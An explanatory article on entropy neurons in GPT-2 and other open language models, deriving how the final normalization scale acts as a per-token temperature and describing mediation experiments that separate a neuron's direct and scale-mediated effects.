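# Entropy neurons and other mechanisms that depend on a language model's final normalization layer

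## What does the final normalization layer do to a model's output?

A language model takes a text and assigns each token in its vocabulary (a word or part of a word) a probability of coming next. Nearly all language models are transformers, which rescale their internal state in a normalization layer just before computing these probabilities. Engineers added normalization layers to keep training stable. Researchers have since found units near the output of trained models, which they call entropy neurons or confidence neurons, that work mostly through this rescaling. These neurons change how confident a prediction is but seldom change which token is most likely. The direct evidence comes from GPT-2, a family of models OpenAI released in 2019, and from open models with up to 8 billion parameters, all far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

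### From a running sum to probabilities

A transformer keeps a vector at every token position, with 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as the sum of the token's embedding, or starting vector, and the output of every layer so far. These layers are of two kinds. Attention layers consist of several heads, each of which copies information from other positions, while MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. Because both kinds only add to the residual stream, a later layer can erase what an earlier one wrote only by adding its negative.

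The output of an MLP layer is a sum too. The layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function. Each entry in the resulting list is a neuron, and its value on a given input is its activation, $n_i$. Each neuron also has an output vector $w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}$, fixed by the model's weights. The layer adds $n_i\,w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}$ to the residual stream for each neuron, so the input text changes only the multiple of that vector that is added. In the main study of entropy neurons, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) concentrate on the last MLP layer because only two steps separate it from the logits.

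Those two steps are the final normalization, which rescales the stream, and the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row per vocabulary token. The unembedding produces one score per token, and these scores are the logits. In GPT-2 Small it maps 768 numbers to 50,257 logits. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, and a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is always $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely.

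### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the older of the two common designs. They wanted to speed up training, and in recurrent networks they also wanted to stop the typical size of a neuron's input from growing or shrinking at every time step. Their layer, LayerNorm, takes one vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates and computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta,\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^2+\epsilon}$$

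Here $\odot$ is coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned weights and biases, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from the coordinates of this one vector, so they differ from token to token.

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that the division did the useful work and that subtracting the mean was dispensable. Their RMSNorm divides by the root mean square instead:

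$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=\frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\odot\gamma,\qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}$$

In experiments on translation, question answering and image tasks, RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7% to 64%. The form of RMSNorm used in language models has no bias term. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, and Meta's LLaMA models use RMSNorm. The normalization scale is the number each method divides by, which is $\sigma$ for LayerNorm and the root mean square for RMSNorm. These scales are equal when the vector's mean is zero.

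Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* that subtracting the mean removes the part of the vector that points along $(1,1,\dots,1)$. The division then rescales what remains to length $\sqrt{d}$, so every residual stream ends up on the same sphere. Multiplying by $\gamma$ deforms that sphere into an ellipsoid.

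Doubling the whole residual stream therefore doesn't change the model's output, because the scale it is divided by doubles too. The output depends only on the direction of the last hidden state, so the model cannot become more confident by making that state longer.

### What folds into the weights and what does not

Most of LayerNorm is linear, and a linear step next to a matrix can merge with that matrix. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by the fixed matrix $C = I-\frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$. Multiplying by $\gamma$ is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix. Putting the final LayerNorm and the unembedding together gives

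$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,\underbrace{W_U\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,C}_{W'}\,x \;+\; \underbrace{W_U\,\beta}_{b}$$

Because the matrix $W'$ and the vector $b$ do not depend on the text, a researcher can compute them once and then ignore $\gamma$, $\beta$ and the centring. Interpretability researchers call this folding, and Stolfo and colleagues do it before they analyze any neuron.

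No fixed matrix can absorb the factor $1/\sigma(x)$, because it depends on $x$. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with batch normalization, an earlier technique that takes its statistics from many training examples. Those statistics are constant after training, so the whole layer can be merged into adjacent weights. LayerNorm has to compute $\sigma(x)$ and divide by it for every token.

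Early evidence that the division in normalization can compute something came from toy networks. *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, a 2022 post by Winsor at the AI safety company Conjecture, showed that small networks with normalization as their only nonlinear step could learn to classify handwritten digits and to separate two interleaved spirals. A linear layer followed by normalization can stretch data along a circle or fold it over, and a few such operations were enough for these tasks. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024) proved related results in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*. For example, no straight line can separate the points (0,0) and (1,1) from (0,1) and (1,0), but they showed that rotating the points, flattening them onto a line and projecting that line onto a circle can. They also proved that such a network can fit any labelling of a set of data points with three neurons per layer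 and a number of normalization layers that grows in proportion to the number of points.

The toy examples show only that a model can use normalization as a nonlinear step. A language model has many other nonlinear steps, and the examples don't imply that it would learn to use this one.

### The scale as a temperature

The last division has a much more limited effect on the output than folding spirals, because only the unembedding and softmax follow it. Its effect resembles that of temperature, which divides all logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax.

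Take three tokens with logits 4, 2 and 0. The softmax gives them probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%, after rounding. With $T=2$ the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities 67%, 24% and 9%. The order is the same, as it must be, since dividing by a positive number cannot reorder anything. But the distribution is flatter. The standard measure of flatness is entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

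which is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum when all tokens are equally likely. In the example it rises from 0.44 to 0.83 (in natural-log units). Higher entropy means lower confidence, at least roughly: Stolfo and colleagues concede that they have no precise definition of confidence and treat entropy as a proxy.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising the temperature never lowers the entropy of a single next-token distribution. The entropy changes at a rate proportional to the variance of the logits under the model's own probabilities, so a small temperature change barely affects a distribution with almost all its probability on one token. They also prove that temperature scaling is the only fixed linear transformation of the logits that keeps the top token the same for every possible input, apart from adding a shared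 constant, which softmax ignores. A final division by a scale therefore has nearly the right form for changing a model's confidence without changing its predictions.

Mattei and Loureiro's entropy guarantee applies to one token at a time and can fail over whole generated texts. They construct an example with two-token texts. After the slightly likelier first token, two second tokens are almost equally likely, while after the other first token, one second token is almost certain. Lowering the temperature makes the likelier first token more common, so over some range of temperatures the total entropy rises.

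In the folded equation above, $W'x$ acts as the raw scores and $\sigma(x)$ as the temperature. This temperature differs from the user's setting in two ways. A user picks $T$ once for all tokens, while the model computes $\sigma$ anew at each position, from the same vector that carries the prediction. Also, in LayerNorm models the fixed term $b$ is not divided by $\sigma$, so when $\sigma$ grows, $b$ gains relative weight and two nearly tied tokens could change order. RMSNorm has no $b$, so the correspondence is exact.

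### Why a movable temperature could be useful

Temperature already has a second career as a repair tool. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that image and text classifiers of that period were systematically overconfident, and that one temperature, fitted on held-out data after training, corrected most of it. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often it is right: of 100 predictions that it makes with 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. To measure the mismatch, Guo and colleagues sort $n$ predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by the probability of the top class and average the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin:

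$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

This is the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. For language models, the class is the next token. Mattei and Loureiro cite evidence that models are fairly well calibrated in this sense after pretraining and become less so after fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

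Applying one temperature to all inputs lowers the loss on some tokens and raises it on others. The training loss on a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. In the three-token example, a temperature of 2 raises the loss from 0.14 to 0.41 if the most likely token comes next, but lowers it from 4.14 to 2.41 if the least likely one does. A model would therefore gain from a high temperature where its top prediction is unreliable and a low one elsewhere. Training favours any mechanism that can distinguish these cases and adjust the logits accordingly, and the normalization scale is one place where that adjustment could happen.

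### Every component moves the scale

Suppose some component adds a vector $v$ to the residual stream. With $\tilde{x}$ and $\tilde{v}$ for the vectors after subtraction of their means, the new scale follows from

$$\sigma_{\text{new}}^2=\sigma^2+\frac{2}{d}\,\tilde{x}\cdot\tilde{v}+\frac{1}{d}\,\lVert\tilde{v}\rVert^2$$

Unless the last two terms cancel or are both zero, the scale changes, and so does the contribution of everything else in the stream. If $\tilde{v}$ is as long as $\tilde{x}$ and at right angles to it, $\sigma$ grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ and every other contribution to the logits shrinks by 29%. In the three-token example, that alone would lower the most likely token's probability from 87% to 77%. Normally $v$ would also change the logits directly, and the two effects would be hard to tell apart. A vector in directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero would act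 almost entirely through the scale.

To find out what a component contributes, researchers commonly use mean ablation. They replace a neuron's activation by its average over many texts, $\bar{n}_i$, which turns the last hidden state into

$$x^{-i}=x+(\bar{n}_i-n_i)\,w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}$$

The neuron's average contribution remains and only its response to the particular text disappears, so any change in the output comes from losing that response.

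To finish the calculation, the experimenter can either let the final normalization compute a new $\sigma$ from $x^{-i}$, as the real model would, or keep the $\sigma$ of the original run. Baroni and colleagues describe the second choice, "freezing LayerNorm", as common practice. It is convenient because, with $\sigma$ constant, the logits are a sum of one term per component. Elhage and colleagues made a related simplification when they left normalization out of their framework because, they said, it merges into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling".

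Holding the scale fixed causes little error if no single component changes the scale much. But the error could be large for a component that acts mainly by changing the scale, because the calculation would show almost none of its effect. Does training produce such components in real language models, and how much of their effect is left out when the scale is held fixed?

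## How can a vector that barely touches the logits change the model's confidence?

A component can change the model's confidence without favouring any token if it adds a long vector in directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero. The vector barely changes the raw scores, but it increases the number that the final normalization divides them by, so the logits shrink and the model becomes less confident. We can work out how long the vector must be, and when it would raise confidence instead of lowering it, before asking whether real neurons do this.

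### Directions with little effect on the logits

A singular value decomposition shows how much a matrix stretches each direction of its input. For the folded unembedding $W'$, which includes the LayerNorm weights and the subtraction of the mean, it reads

$$W'=\sigma_1a_1v_1^{\top}+\sigma_2a_2v_2^{\top}+\dots+\sigma_da_dv_d^{\top}$$

The numbers $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_d$ are the singular values, in descending order and never negative. They are not normalization scales. The $v_i$ are unit vectors in the residual stream, all at right angles to one another, and the $a_i$ are the matching patterns of change across the vocabulary. Adding one unit along $v_i$ moves the logits by a distance of $\sigma_i$ before the division. A vector $v=\sum_i c_i v_i$ moves them by

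$$\lVert W'v\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2c_i^2}$$

If $v$ lies entirely in the last $k$ directions, this distance is at most $\sigma_{d-k+1}\lVert v\rVert$. When those singular values are tiny, even a long vector barely changes the logits. Stolfo and colleagues call the span of the last $k$ singular vectors the effective null space. A true null space contains only vectors that the matrix maps to exactly zero. Researchers choose the cut-off $k$, and Stolfo and colleagues used 12 of 768 directions for GPT-2 Small and 40 of 4,096 for LLaMA2 7B.

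A vector can also move the logits a long way without changing the model's probabilities. Raising all 50,257 of GPT-2's logits by 3 moves them a distance of about 670, but the softmax output stays the same because every logit rises by the same amount. A singular value decomposition of the original unembedding would give such a direction a large singular value. Stolfo and colleagues avoid this by first subtracting the average row from the unembedding, which puts any direction that only adds a shared constant to the logits in the null space.

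In a LayerNorm model, the direction $(1,1,\dots,1)$ also has a singular value of zero, but a component can't change the model's confidence by writing along it. LayerNorm subtracts the mean before dividing, which removes anything written in that direction, so the logits stay the same.

### The same scores over a larger scale

Let $r$ be the last hidden state after subtraction of its mean, $s$ its normalization scale, and $v$ a vector from the effective null space, also with mean zero. Leaving the bias aside for now, the logits before and after the addition of $v$ are

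$$z=\frac{W'r}{s},\qquad z_{\text{new}}=\frac{W'r+W'v}{s_{\text{new}}}\approx\frac{s}{s_{\text{new}}}\,z$$

because $W'v$ is close to zero. The scale changes as it does for any added vector, which in this notation means

$$s_{\text{new}}^2=s^2+\frac{2}{d}\,r\cdot v+\frac{1}{d}\,\lVert v\rVert^2$$

GPT-2 Small has $d=768$, so if $s=10$, the length of $r$ is about 277. Suppose we add a null-space vector of length 200 at right angles to $r$. The middle term is zero and the last is $40{,}000/768\approx 52.1$, so the squared scale rises from 100 to 152.1 and the scale from 10 to 12.33. This divides every logit by 1.233. If three tokens with logits 5, 3 and 1 hold nearly all the probability, their logits become 4.05, 2.43 and 0.81. The top token's probability falls from 87% to 81% and the entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.57 nats (natural-log units), but the ranking doesn't change.

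As Mattei and Loureiro's variance result implies, the same change of scale has less effect on the entropy when the model is nearly certain. If a factor $\beta$ multiplies all logits, the exact rate is

$$\frac{dH}{d\beta}=-\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_{p_\beta}(z)$$

as *On-Policy Residual Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) states it. In the example the variance starts at 0.63 and $\beta$ falls by 0.19, which predicts a rise of about 0.12 nats, close to the actual 0.13. With logits of 10, 3 and 1 the same vector would lower the top probability only from 99.9% to 99.6%, and the entropy would rise by just 0.02 nats.

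In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) proposed this mechanism when they found a final-layer neuron with large weights and almost no direct effect on the logits. They compared its effect to raising the sampling temperature by hand.

### Why the vector must be long, and when it raises confidence

The effect of a vector at right angles to $r$ depends on the square of its length. The vector in the example was 72% as long as the centred residual stream, and it raised the scale by 23%. A vector a tenth as long, of length 20, would raise it by only 0.26%. So a component that works this way must produce a very large output, unless the residual stream already has a part in the null space.

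Suppose it does. Split $r$ into a part $r_\perp$ at right angles to the null space and a part $u$ inside it. Only $r_\perp$ contributes appreciably to the logits, but both parts contribute to the scale. After the addition of $v$, and ignoring the tiny constant $\epsilon$,

$$s_{\text{new}}^2=\frac{\lVert r_\perp\rVert^2+\lVert u+v\rVert^2}{d}$$

If $v$ points the same way as $u$, the scale grows faster than before. If $v$ points the opposite way, it cancels some of $u$, so the scale shrinks and the model becomes more confident. The table continues the example with the same starting scale and a $u$ of length 200.

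| Vector added | Scale | Logits | Top probability | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 5, 3, 1 | 87% | 0.44 |
| Length 200, at right angles to $r$ | 12.3 | 4.05, 2.43, 0.81 | 81% | 0.57 |
| Length 200, along $u$ | 16.0 | 3.12, 1.87, 0.62 | 73% | 0.73 |
| Length 200, against $u$ | 6.9 | 7.22, 4.33, 1.44 | 94% | 0.23 |

When $r$ already has a part in the null space, a short vector can also change the scale noticeably. Adding a vector of length 20 along $u$ raises the scale by 5.3%, about twenty times as much as adding a vector of the same length at right angles to $r$. For short vectors along $u$, the effect is roughly proportional to length, because the term with $r\cdot v$ is the largest.

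Confidence can rise this way only up to a limit. The scale is lowest when $v=-u$, because nothing is then left in the null space to cancel. Lengthening $v$ further increases the scale, which returns to its original value at $v=-2u$. So a neuron whose output keeps growing in this direction could first raise confidence and then lower it.

Real models keep a substantial part of their hidden state in these directions. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) decomposed the unembedding without the normalization weights and measured how much of the final normalized state lay along the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values. On average, those directions held 24% of the state's squared length in Llama-3.1-8B and 69% in Qwen3-8B.

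GPT-2 also shows signs of both the raising and the lowering. In a GPT-2 Medium model, Gurnee and colleagues found two neurons whose output vectors point in nearly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.886). Increasing the activation of one raised the scale and the entropy, and increasing the activation of the other lowered both. They also saw cases where increasing the entropy-raising neuron's activation lowered the entropy, and suggested that the true mechanism may be more complicated. The $r\cdot v$ term could produce such cases, but they did not test that explanation.

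A direction can lie in the null space and still have little effect on confidence. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined directions that a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations into simpler parts, had found in a model with RMSNorm. Removing one null-space direction changed the entropy far more than removing others, which hardly changed it. This difference is consistent with the formula, because removing a short component barely changes the length of the whole vector.

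### The bias that the division leaves alone

The division does not touch $b$, the fixed vector of logits that comes from GPT-2's LayerNorm bias. With $b$ included, the logits after the addition of $v$ are

$$z_{\text{new}}\approx\frac{W'r}{s_{\text{new}}}+b$$

As the scale grows, the output therefore drifts towards $\mathrm{softmax}(b)$, whereas a rising temperature would take it towards equal probabilities for all tokens.

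In GPT-2 Small that end point favours common words. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that the logit this bias gives each token rises with the token's frequency in the training corpus, with a rank correlation of 0.78. When they removed the bias, the divergence between the model's average prediction and the corpus frequencies rose from 0.14 to 0.83 in GPT-2 Small, but only from 0.14 to 0.17 in GPT-2 Large and XL.

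A change in scale can reverse a near tie between two tokens. Suppose a rare token has a raw score of 5.2 and no bias, and a common token has a raw score of 4.0 and a bias of 1.0. The rare token leads by 5.2 to 5.0. If the scale grows by a factor of 1.233, the raw scores fall to 4.22 and 3.24, and the common token leads by 4.24 to 4.22. For this factor, a reversal requires the lead to be less than 0.233 times the difference in bias. Most leads are probably larger than that, but the claim that the ranking stays the same is only an approximation in GPT-2.

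### The null space of GPT-2 Small

The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small has an unusually clear null space. Stolfo and colleagues plotted its 768 singular values in descending order and found that they drop sharply to almost zero near index 755, so about a dozen directions have almost no effect on the logits.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) found the same gap while testing an attack that infers the width of a model's hidden state from its outputs. The attack gave nearly the right answer for every model tested except GPT-2 Small, where it found 757 dimensions instead of 768. A calculation with higher numerical precision showed that all 768 were in use, but that the smallest dozen or so singular values were far smaller than the rest. The null space is therefore approximate even in GPT-2 Small.

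The shape of the matrix doesn't make such a gap likely. The unembedding maps 768 numbers to 50,257, so it can easily keep every direction distinct. If its entries were independent random numbers of equal variance, the smallest singular value would be about 78% of the largest. The trained matrix is not random. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) analyzed GPT-2's embedding matrix, which the model also uses as its unembedding, without folding in the LayerNorm weights. Between 10 and 30 singular values stood well above the others, and the rest quickly levelled off. This structure explains a few very large values, but not a dozen that are almost zero.

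A null space is also surprising because output directions are scarce. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) considers a table $A$ of the true log-probabilities, with a row for each context and a column for each token. If the model's width $d$ is less than $\mathrm{rank}(A)-1$, the model must give the wrong distribution for at least one context, however good its other layers are. The rank of $A$ for natural language is unknown, but the paper argues that it is high. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) capped the rank of the output matrix and found that predictions became noticeably worse once the cap fell below about 1,000. This suggests that GPT-2 Small's 768 directions are too few, yet the model leaves a dozen of them almost unused for output.

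Giving up a dozen directions may limit the model less than it seems, since they are only 1.6% of the total. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) shows that the limit on rank doesn't stop a model from picking the right top token and giving it the right probability, even with two dimensions. The model loses detail in the rest of the distribution. Components inside the network can also use directions with little effect on the output to exchange information without disturbing the prediction. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout, the random zeroing of activations during training, is part of the reason training leaves these directions free.

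### Small singular values that still matter

Other models lack such a sharp boundary. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, found that the unembedding of LLaMA2 13B has one very large singular value, followed by a long tail that declines only at the very end. The 7B and 70B versions look similar. Cancedda called the last 5% of directions the "dark" subspace, but the spectrum has no clear break there. In the Pythia, Llama and Qwen models that Xu examined, with up to 8 billion parameters, the singular values also decline smoothly into the last 5%. Only the two Qwen models have singular values near zero, two in one model and three in the other.

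In most of these models, then, vectors in the "null space" still move the logits substantially. The mean squared singular value over the last 5% of directions is 31% to 41% of the mean over all directions, so a vector spread evenly over that 5% would move the logits more than half as far as a typical vector of the same length.

How far the logits move can also be a poor guide to how much a prediction changes, because distance counts every token equally. Suppose a model is undecided between "cup" and "glass". Raising one word's logit by 0.5 and lowering the other's by 0.5 moves the logits a distance of only 0.7, but changes the odds between the two words by a factor of 2.7. Moving each of 50,257 logits up or down at random by 0.1 moves them a distance of 22, but changes those odds by a factor of at most 1.2.

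Xu tested whether the last 5% of directions carry differences of the first sort. For 1,024 web documents per model, Xu replaced the part of the final hidden state in those directions with its average, holding the normalization scale fixed, and compared the effect with that of equally long changes in random directions. The changes in the last 5% moved the logits less than the random ones but changed the predicted distribution several times as much. They changed the top token in 25% to 48% of documents, compared with 10% to 29% for the random changes. The typical document's loss rose no more than under a random change, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess loss.

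These results suggest that a vector written to the smallest singular directions can act directly through the logits, not only through the normalization scale. Xu repeated the comparison on code, at other positions in the text and in instruction-tuned models, and also let the model recompute its scale. The effect on the predicted distribution was 1.00 to 1.21 times as large with recomputing as without it, so most of the effect came directly through the logits.

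Xu's results don't contradict the derivation, because it assumes singular values close to zero and most of Xu's directions have larger ones. In the Qwen models, the few near-zero directions accounted for about 40% of the squared length of the change. The full change affected predictions about 4 times as much as a random change of equal length. With the near-zero directions left out, the remaining change affected predictions about 8 times as much as a random change of equal length. The near-zero directions had added length but almost no direct effect, as the derivation requires.

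Xu did not test GPT-2, whose dozen near-zero directions fit the derivation much better than a smooth tail does. The experiment also replaced everything in the last 5% of directions at once, whereas a single neuron writes along one fixed vector that may avoid the sensitive directions. But in a model with a smooth spectrum, we can't conclude that a neuron works through the scale just because it writes along the smallest singular directions. To establish that, we have to measure the neuron's effect with the scale free to change and again with the scale held fixed.

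## How are entropy neurons identified, and what shows that normalization carries their effect?

Stolfo and colleagues measured neurons' effects on the loss in GPT-2 Small with and without the normalization scale held fixed. For six neurons in the last MLP layer, fixing the scale removed up to about 80% of the neuron's effect, while for 100 random neurons it made no significant difference. Two other groups had already noticed neurons of this kind, one by looking at which tokens a neuron favours and the other by looking for unusually large weights.

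### How researchers found them

*VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) presents a tool that draws a single run of GPT-2 as a graph. The tool labels each neuron using the logit lens, which passes the neuron's output vector alone through the final normalization and the unembedding, then lists the top-scoring tokens. While browsing the graphs, Katz and Belinkov noticed neurons that seemed to be active on every input. To check, they ran GPT-2 Medium on 100 factual prompts that it completes correctly, such as "The capital of Norway is". In each of the last six layers, at least one of the 4,096 neurons ranked among the layer's 100 most active more than 85% of the time.

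These neurons had exceptionally long output vectors, but the logit lens mapped them to unusually flat distributions over tokens. Katz and Belinkov called them regularization neurons and guessed that the neurons add a kind of constant bias to the residual stream, but did not test this by changing activations.

The logit lens could not have revealed an effect through the normalization scale. It normalizes the neuron's vector alone, which removes differences in length, so it shows only how the vector's direction affects the logits. It can also mislead when the vector is in the null space, because the vector then has no effect on the logits and almost all that remains is the LayerNorm bias, which favours common words in GPT-2 Small. This may be why the lens returned function words such as "the" for at least one of these neurons in each of the six layers.

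In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues examined the neurons with the largest weights in copies of GPT-2 that another group had trained from scratch. The training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so they reasoned that a neuron would keep large weights only if those weights lowered the loss. Most of these neurons responded only to the token that marks the start of a text. But the neuron with the 15th largest weights, out of 98,304 in the medium-sized model, also had the most uniform effect on the logits of any neuron. This was neuron 945 in the last layer, for which they proposed the scale mechanism.

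A test of this proposal set the activation of neuron 945 to a series of fixed values and did the same for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Raising neuron 945's activation increased the normalization scale and the entropy but hardly changed the rank of the correct next token. The loss rose when the model had been underconfident and fell when it had been overconfident. A copy of GPT-2 Small contains similar neurons.

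The experiment has two limitations. The random neurons came from the 90% with the smallest weights, so at the same activation they added shorter vectors than the entropy neurons did, which explains some of the contrast in scale. The experimenters also set the activations themselves and, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, forcing a neuron to a high value doesn't show that the model uses it to regulate its uncertainty. Showing that requires measuring the neuron's effect at the activations it has on ordinary text.

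### Three measures that need only the weights

Stolfo and colleagues first had to decide which neurons to test. They looked for final-layer neurons with a long output vector and little direct effect on the logits. The length is the norm of the output vector, $\lVert w_{\text{out}}\rVert$. For the effect on the logits they adapted a measure from Gurnee and colleagues, called LogitVar. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, write it out token by token:

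$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w_{\text{out}})=\mathrm{Var}_{t}\left(\frac{w_U^{(t)}\cdot w_{\text{out}}}{\lVert w_U^{(t)}\rVert\,\lVert w_{\text{out}}\rVert}\right)$$

Here $w_U^{(t)}$ is the row of the unembedding for token $t$. The fraction is the cosine between this row and the neuron's output vector, and the variance is taken over all 50,257 tokens. The variance is high for a neuron that promotes a few particular tokens, because its cosines are large with their rows and small with the rest, and it is near zero for a neuron that affects all tokens about equally.

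Once Stolfo and colleagues have subtracted the average row from the unembedding, its rows add up to zero, which gives

$$\sum_t \lVert w_U^{(t)}\rVert\cos\theta_t=0,$$

where $\theta_t$ is the angle for token $t$. If all the cosines are equal, this equation forces them to be zero. A LogitVar of exactly zero therefore means that the output vector is at right angles to every token's row, which puts it in the null space. For comparison, a vector pointing in a random direction in 768 dimensions has a LogitVar of at most about 1/768, or 0.0013, on average.

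The null-space fraction measures the same property using the singular value decomposition:

$$\rho_i=\frac{\lVert V_0^{\top}w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}\rVert}$$

The columns of $V_0$ are the last $k$ singular vectors, with $k=12$ for GPT-2 Small. The value of $\rho$ ranges from 0 for a neuron that avoids those 12 directions to 1 for a neuron that writes only into them. A random vector would have $\rho$ of about $\sqrt{12/768}$, or 0.125.

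Because $\rho$ compares lengths, not squared lengths, a vector with a high $\rho$ can still have a large component outside the null space. At $\rho=0.9$, that component is 44% as long as the whole vector, and at $\rho=0.98$ it is still 20% as long.

LogitVar and $\rho$ should agree in GPT-2 Small, which has a clear null space. They can disagree in a model whose singular values decline smoothly. LogitVar doesn't need a cutoff for the null space, but $\rho$ depends on where the researcher sets one and counts all directions below it as equally inert.

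The three measures are computed without running the model on any text, so they don't capture how much a neuron's activation varies. A neuron whose activation hardly varies has little influence on confidence, even if its output vector is long. The measures can be used to pick candidates, but only an experiment on real inputs can show that a candidate affects the output.

### Two routes from a neuron to the loss

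A neuron in the last MLP layer can affect the model's output only by changing the raw scores or the scale that divides them, because no other layer uses the neuron's output. The neuron that lowered entropy in Gurnee and colleagues' experiment is in the second-to-last layer, so it can also act through the last layer, and those two routes would not account for its whole effect.

For a final-layer neuron we can write both routes down. As before, let $r$ be the last hidden state after subtraction of its mean, $s$ its normalization scale, $z$ the logits and $b$ the part of them that comes from the LayerNorm bias. Mean ablation changes the neuron's activation by $\delta=\bar{n}_i-n_i$. With $w$ for the neuron's output vector, also with mean zero, the logits change by approximately

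$$\Delta z\;\approx\;\frac{\delta}{s}\,W'w\;-\;\frac{\Delta s}{s}\,(z-b),\qquad \frac{\Delta s}{s}\approx\frac{\delta\,(r\cdot w)}{d\,s^2}+\frac{\delta^2\lVert w\rVert^2}{2\,d\,s^2}$$

as long as the changes are small. The first term of $\Delta z$ is the direct route, and the second is the route through the scale.

Stolfo and colleagues separate the two routes with a method from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Here, the cause is the neuron's activation and the intermediate variable is the normalization scale. The procedure has four steps.

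1. They run GPT-2 Small on 100 sequences of 256 tokens each, 25,600 tokens in all, from C4, a large collection of web text. They record the average activation of each final-layer neuron.
2. They mean-ablate one neuron at a time, which turns the last hidden state $x$ into $x^{-i}$.
3. They compute a new scale from $x^{-i}$, as the real model would, and measure how much the loss on the next token changes. The average size of this change is the total effect.
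4. They repeat the calculation with $x^{-i}$ but divide by the scale from the original run. The average size of the change is now the direct effect.

In symbols, with $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss on the token that actually comes next,

$$\mathrm{TE}(i)=\mathbb{E}\left|\mathcal{L}\!\left(\frac{W'x}{s(x)}+b\right)-\mathcal{L}\!\left(\frac{W'x^{-i}}{s(x^{-i})}+b\right)\right|$$

$$\mathrm{DE}(i)=\mathbb{E}\left|\mathcal{L}\!\left(\frac{W'x}{s(x)}+b\right)-\mathcal{L}\!\left(\frac{W'x^{-i}}{s(x)}+b\right)\right|$$

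The formulas differ only in the last denominator. Stolfo and colleagues use $1-\mathrm{DE}/\mathrm{TE}$ as the fraction of the neuron's effect that acts through normalization. This fraction is near 0 if freezing the scale makes no difference and near 1 if freezing it removes the effect.

In a hypothetical example, three tokens have logits 5, 3 and 1, with no bias, and the first token comes next, so the loss is 0.143. Ablating a neuron has the direct effect of raising the second logit by 0.02, and it also shrinks the scale so that all logits grow by 5%. Together, these changes lower the loss by 0.0119. Holding the scale at its old value leaves only the direct effect, which raises the loss by 0.0024. For this single token the ratio is $1-0.0024/0.0119$, or 0.80.

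### What the test found in GPT-2 Small

The six neurons that Stolfo and colleagues tested are numbers 584, 1611, 2123, 2378, 2870 and 2910 of the 3,072 in the last layer. All six write almost exclusively into the null space. Their total effects were substantially larger than their direct effects, and for some, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. For the 100 random neurons, the total and direct effects were about the same.

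Single neurons change the loss only slightly. Stolfo and colleagues plot typical changes of at most about 0.04 nats per token, while Baroni and colleagues measured an average loss of 3.1 nats for GPT-2 Small on a different set of web text. So a neuron can act mostly through normalization and still have little effect on the average prediction.

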